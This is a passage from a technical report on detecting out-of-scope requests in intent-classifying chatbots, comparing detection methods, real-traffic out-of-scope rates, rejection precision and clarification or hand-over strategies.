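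As an invented example, suppose a is 10 and the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.93 to each of two unsupported requests. One is at a distance of 0.8 from the nearest example, so its confidence drops to 0.19 and the system rejects it. The other is the water-bill question, at a distance of 0.1, and its confidence only drops to 0.91. The method adds an extra penalty if the nearest example is labelled OOS, so it can catch the water-bill question if the developer has supplied similar OOS examples.

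The paper's comparison of near and far requests depends on such examples, because the researchers used some queries from the withheld intents as out-of-scope (OOS) training data. The alternative in the table adds an OOS class to the intent classifier.

| Method | OOS recall, same domain | OOS recall, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Extra OOS class | 92.8% | 32.7% |
| Discounted confidence | 80.8% | 71.4% |

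Unlike in Zhang and colleagues' results, near requests were easier to detect here, because both methods had used labelled examples of the same withheld intents. The two columns also average over different datasets. The paper calls the methods "on par" on near requests, but the extra class detected 12 percentage points more of them.

All of HINT3's real out-of-scope queries were put in the "other domains" group, including "Can diabetic patient have it", sent to the supplement retailer, and a complaint that the gaming app had stopped responding while the user was joining a team. The result for "other domains" therefore includes some requests that resemble supported ones.

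HINT3 was the hardest part of the benchmark. The discounting method had an average AUROC of 92.6% across all datasets but 82.8% on HINT3, where it rejected 54.9% of out-of-scope queries and classified 69.4% of supported ones correctly. Using the classifier's top confidence alone rejected fewer out-of-scope queries (43.7%) but classified more supported ones correctly (75.1%).

IBM also ran the detector on a random 10% of live traffic for months before users saw its results. For more than 85% of queries, the top confidence changed by less than 10%. This suggests the new detector wouldn't disrupt customers' existing chatbots, but it doesn't show whether rejections became more accurate.

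### How much real traffic is out of scope

Arora, the first author of HINT3, also led a later study at Amazon that found lower shares (Arora et al., 2024). The study tested language models on two sets of queries from a deployed shopping assistant and one set from a question forum.

| Source of the queries | Number | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Mattress chatbot | 397 | 42% |
| Fitness chatbot | 991 | 54% |
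| Gaming chatbot | 983 | 72% |
| Shopping assistant, 8 intents | 466 | 27% |
| Shopping assistant, 13 intents | 894 | 10% |
| Question forum, 13 intents | 486 | 12% |

The Amazon researchers prepared their data splits for the experiments, so the last three shares may not match live traffic. Claude 3 Haiku rejected 96% of out-of-scope queries in the first shopping set and 59% in the second, but only 4% in the forum set.

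A recent study of a smartwatch assistant counts rejections instead. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, analysed six months of data from more than 500 German-speaking users, mostly aged 60 to 90. The assistant gave a fallback reply to 6% to 7% of requests. After removing duplicates and replies given in the middle of a dialogue, the researchers labelled 3,030 rejected utterances:

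| What the watch had rejected | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speech not meant for the watch | 2,138 | 70.6% |
| Supported request | 731 | 24.1% |
| Unsupported request | 103 | 3.4% |
| Vague request or several intents | 58 | 1.9% |

Of the 892 rejected utterances that users addressed to the watch, 82% were supported requests and 12% were clear requests for something it couldn't do. If these shares held for all rejections, the watch would wrongly reject about 1.6% of all requests and correctly reject about 0.2% as unsupported. The 0.2% can't be compared with HINT3's figure because it excludes unsupported requests that the watch accepted.

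### How real queries differ from crowdsourced ones

HINT3's messages, unlike CLINC150's single-intent English queries, contain slang, acronyms and misspellings, and some mix languages. On the watch, speech recognition added errors, such as turning "Puls messen" (measure pulse) into "Pultmessen".

None of these studies directly compares the length of real and crowdsourced queries. Clear requests to the watch averaged 31 characters, and many HINT3 examples are only a few words long. Long messages cause problems too. *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns* (Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 conversations with a Dutch public transport chatbot. The most common content-related problem was customers giving too much information, such as a long story about an aunt's illness that ended with a request to change a ticket's date.

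Ambiguity and multiple intents are harder to measure. Only six of the 3,030 rejected utterances in the smartwatch data had several intents, but the classifier may accept a request with two supported intents under one of them, which would keep it out of this dataset. All three Amazon datasets allow a query to have more than one correct intent, but a standard softmax classifier returns only one label.

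The lockdown questions show that near OOS requests occur in real traffic, but their frequency is unknown. Researchers could estimate it from HINT3 by having annotators name the closest supported intent for each OOS query and judge how similar the two are.

### How often a rejection is correct

In the CLINC150 tests described earlier, RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance rejected 6.8% of supported queries at 95% OOS recall. If π is the share of traffic that is out of scope, the share of rejections that are correct is

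precision = 0.95π / [0.95π + 0.068(1 − π)].

The table applies this formula to 10,000 requests.

| OOS share | OOS requests rejected | Supported requests rejected | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 673 | 12% |
| 5% | 475 | 646 | 42% |
| 18.2%, as in CLINC150 | 1,727 | 556 | 76% |
| 42%, as for the mattress chatbot | 3,990 | 394 | 91% |

These rates date from 2021 and come from crowdsourced queries, so they are probably too favourable for real queries. On HINT3, IBM's detector accepted 71% of out-of-scope requests when it accepted 95% of supported ones. If 5% of traffic were out of scope, only 23% of its rejections would be correct. Zaera and colleagues measured this share at about 51% on company data after fine-tuning.

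Whether 42% is acceptable depends on how harmful each type of error is. Compared with a system that never rejects anything, the detector in the 5% row prevents 475 wrong acceptances but makes 646 needless rejections. It is worth using if a wrong acceptance does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a needless rejection. At an OOS share of 1%, a wrong acceptance would have to do at least 7.1 times as much harm.

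None of these studies measures the monetary cost of wrongly accepting or rejecting a request. Schneider and colleagues consider wrong actions and replies to background speech high risk, and a needless rejection low risk because it adds only one more turn. But the watch also places emergency calls, and they acknowledge that missing a request for one would be highly damaging. A single threshold for all intents can't account for the greater harm of rejecting these requests.

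### What to do after a doubtful score

A needless rejection costs less if the system does something more helpful than apologise. den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, propose a rule based on the number of plausible intents:

1. On labelled requests kept apart from training, compute one minus the probability that the classifier gives the correct intent.
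2. Choose a cutoff that covers a desired share of these scores. With 99 requests and a target of 90%, it is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new request, keep every intent whose score is no higher than the cutoff.
4. If one intent remains, answer. If a few remain, ask the user to choose. If there are too many, ask the user to rephrase or pass the conversation to a person.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.85, so an intent needs a probability of at least 0.15 to remain a candidate. If "move money for the gas bill" gets 0.50 for a transfer and 0.45 for a bill payment, both remain and the assistant asks which one the customer means. If the water-bill question gets 0.93 for paying a bill, only that intent remains and the assistant gives a wrong answer without asking.

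The method guarantees that the remaining intents include the correct one at the chosen rate, on average over requests like those used to set the cutoff. The guarantee doesn't apply to out-of-scope requests, because they have no correct intent on the list.

A live test supports offering users alternatives. Følstad and Taylor (2020), in *Conversational Repair in Chatbots for Customer Service*, compared 700 dialogues from before and after a chatbot began to express uncertainty and suggest likely intents when its confidence was low. Inadequate answers appeared to fall substantially, but the chance of a successful outcome changed little. Users were not randomly assigned, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed.

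People seem to prefer being handed over to a human. In the Dutch transport conversations, 49% of the chatbot's 117 repair attempts were hand-overs and 27% were requests to repeat or rephrase. Braggaar and colleagues then showed 150 people examples of three responses. Handing over did best for trust and attitude to the brand, followed by offering options and then asking the user to repeat. The experiment measured opinions, not whether customers got what they needed or what the extra staff time cost.

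The number of hand-overs a chatbot offers is also a poor guide to how many take place. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a randomised test of two versions of a production assistant with 2,674 users. Replies offering to connect the user to a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5%, but actual hand-overs fell only from 8.6% to 8.2%.

The best response also depends on why the system rejected the request. The watch should ignore background speech, explain its limits after an unsupported request, and carry out a supported request that was rejected by mistake. Schneider and colleagues trained a second classifier to sort rejected utterances that were meant for the watch into 18 supported skills, "unavailable" or "unclear". The classifier was right 84% of the time, compared with about 76% for the best of three small language models. The study didn't test whether users then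 got what they wanted.

### Errors that logs don't reveal

Businesses often judge a chatbot by containment, the share of conversations that end without poor quality causing a handoff to a person. A customer who gets the wrong answer and leaves without complaining can count as a success by this measure. Similarly, the smartwatch data includes only rejected utterances, so it can't be used to measure how often the watch carried out the wrong action.

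Labelling more logs would help, but annotators have to guess what a user wanted from a short transcript. Logs also omit requests that users have stopped making. A customer who learns that a chatbot can't unblock a card may call next time, which lowers the measured share of out-of-scope requests even though detection hasn't improved. For privacy reasons, the industrial partner in *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026) couldn't share customer conversations, so the researchers added artificial noise to BANKING77 and CLINC150 instead.

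To find out-of-scope requests that its assistant wrongly accepted, a company has to check a random sample of accepted requests. In the example with 5% of traffic out of scope, the detector accepts 8,879 of 10,000 requests, of which 25 are out of scope. A reviewer who checked 1,000 accepted requests would find about three, too few to tell whether out-of-scope requests that resemble supported ones are a particular problem.
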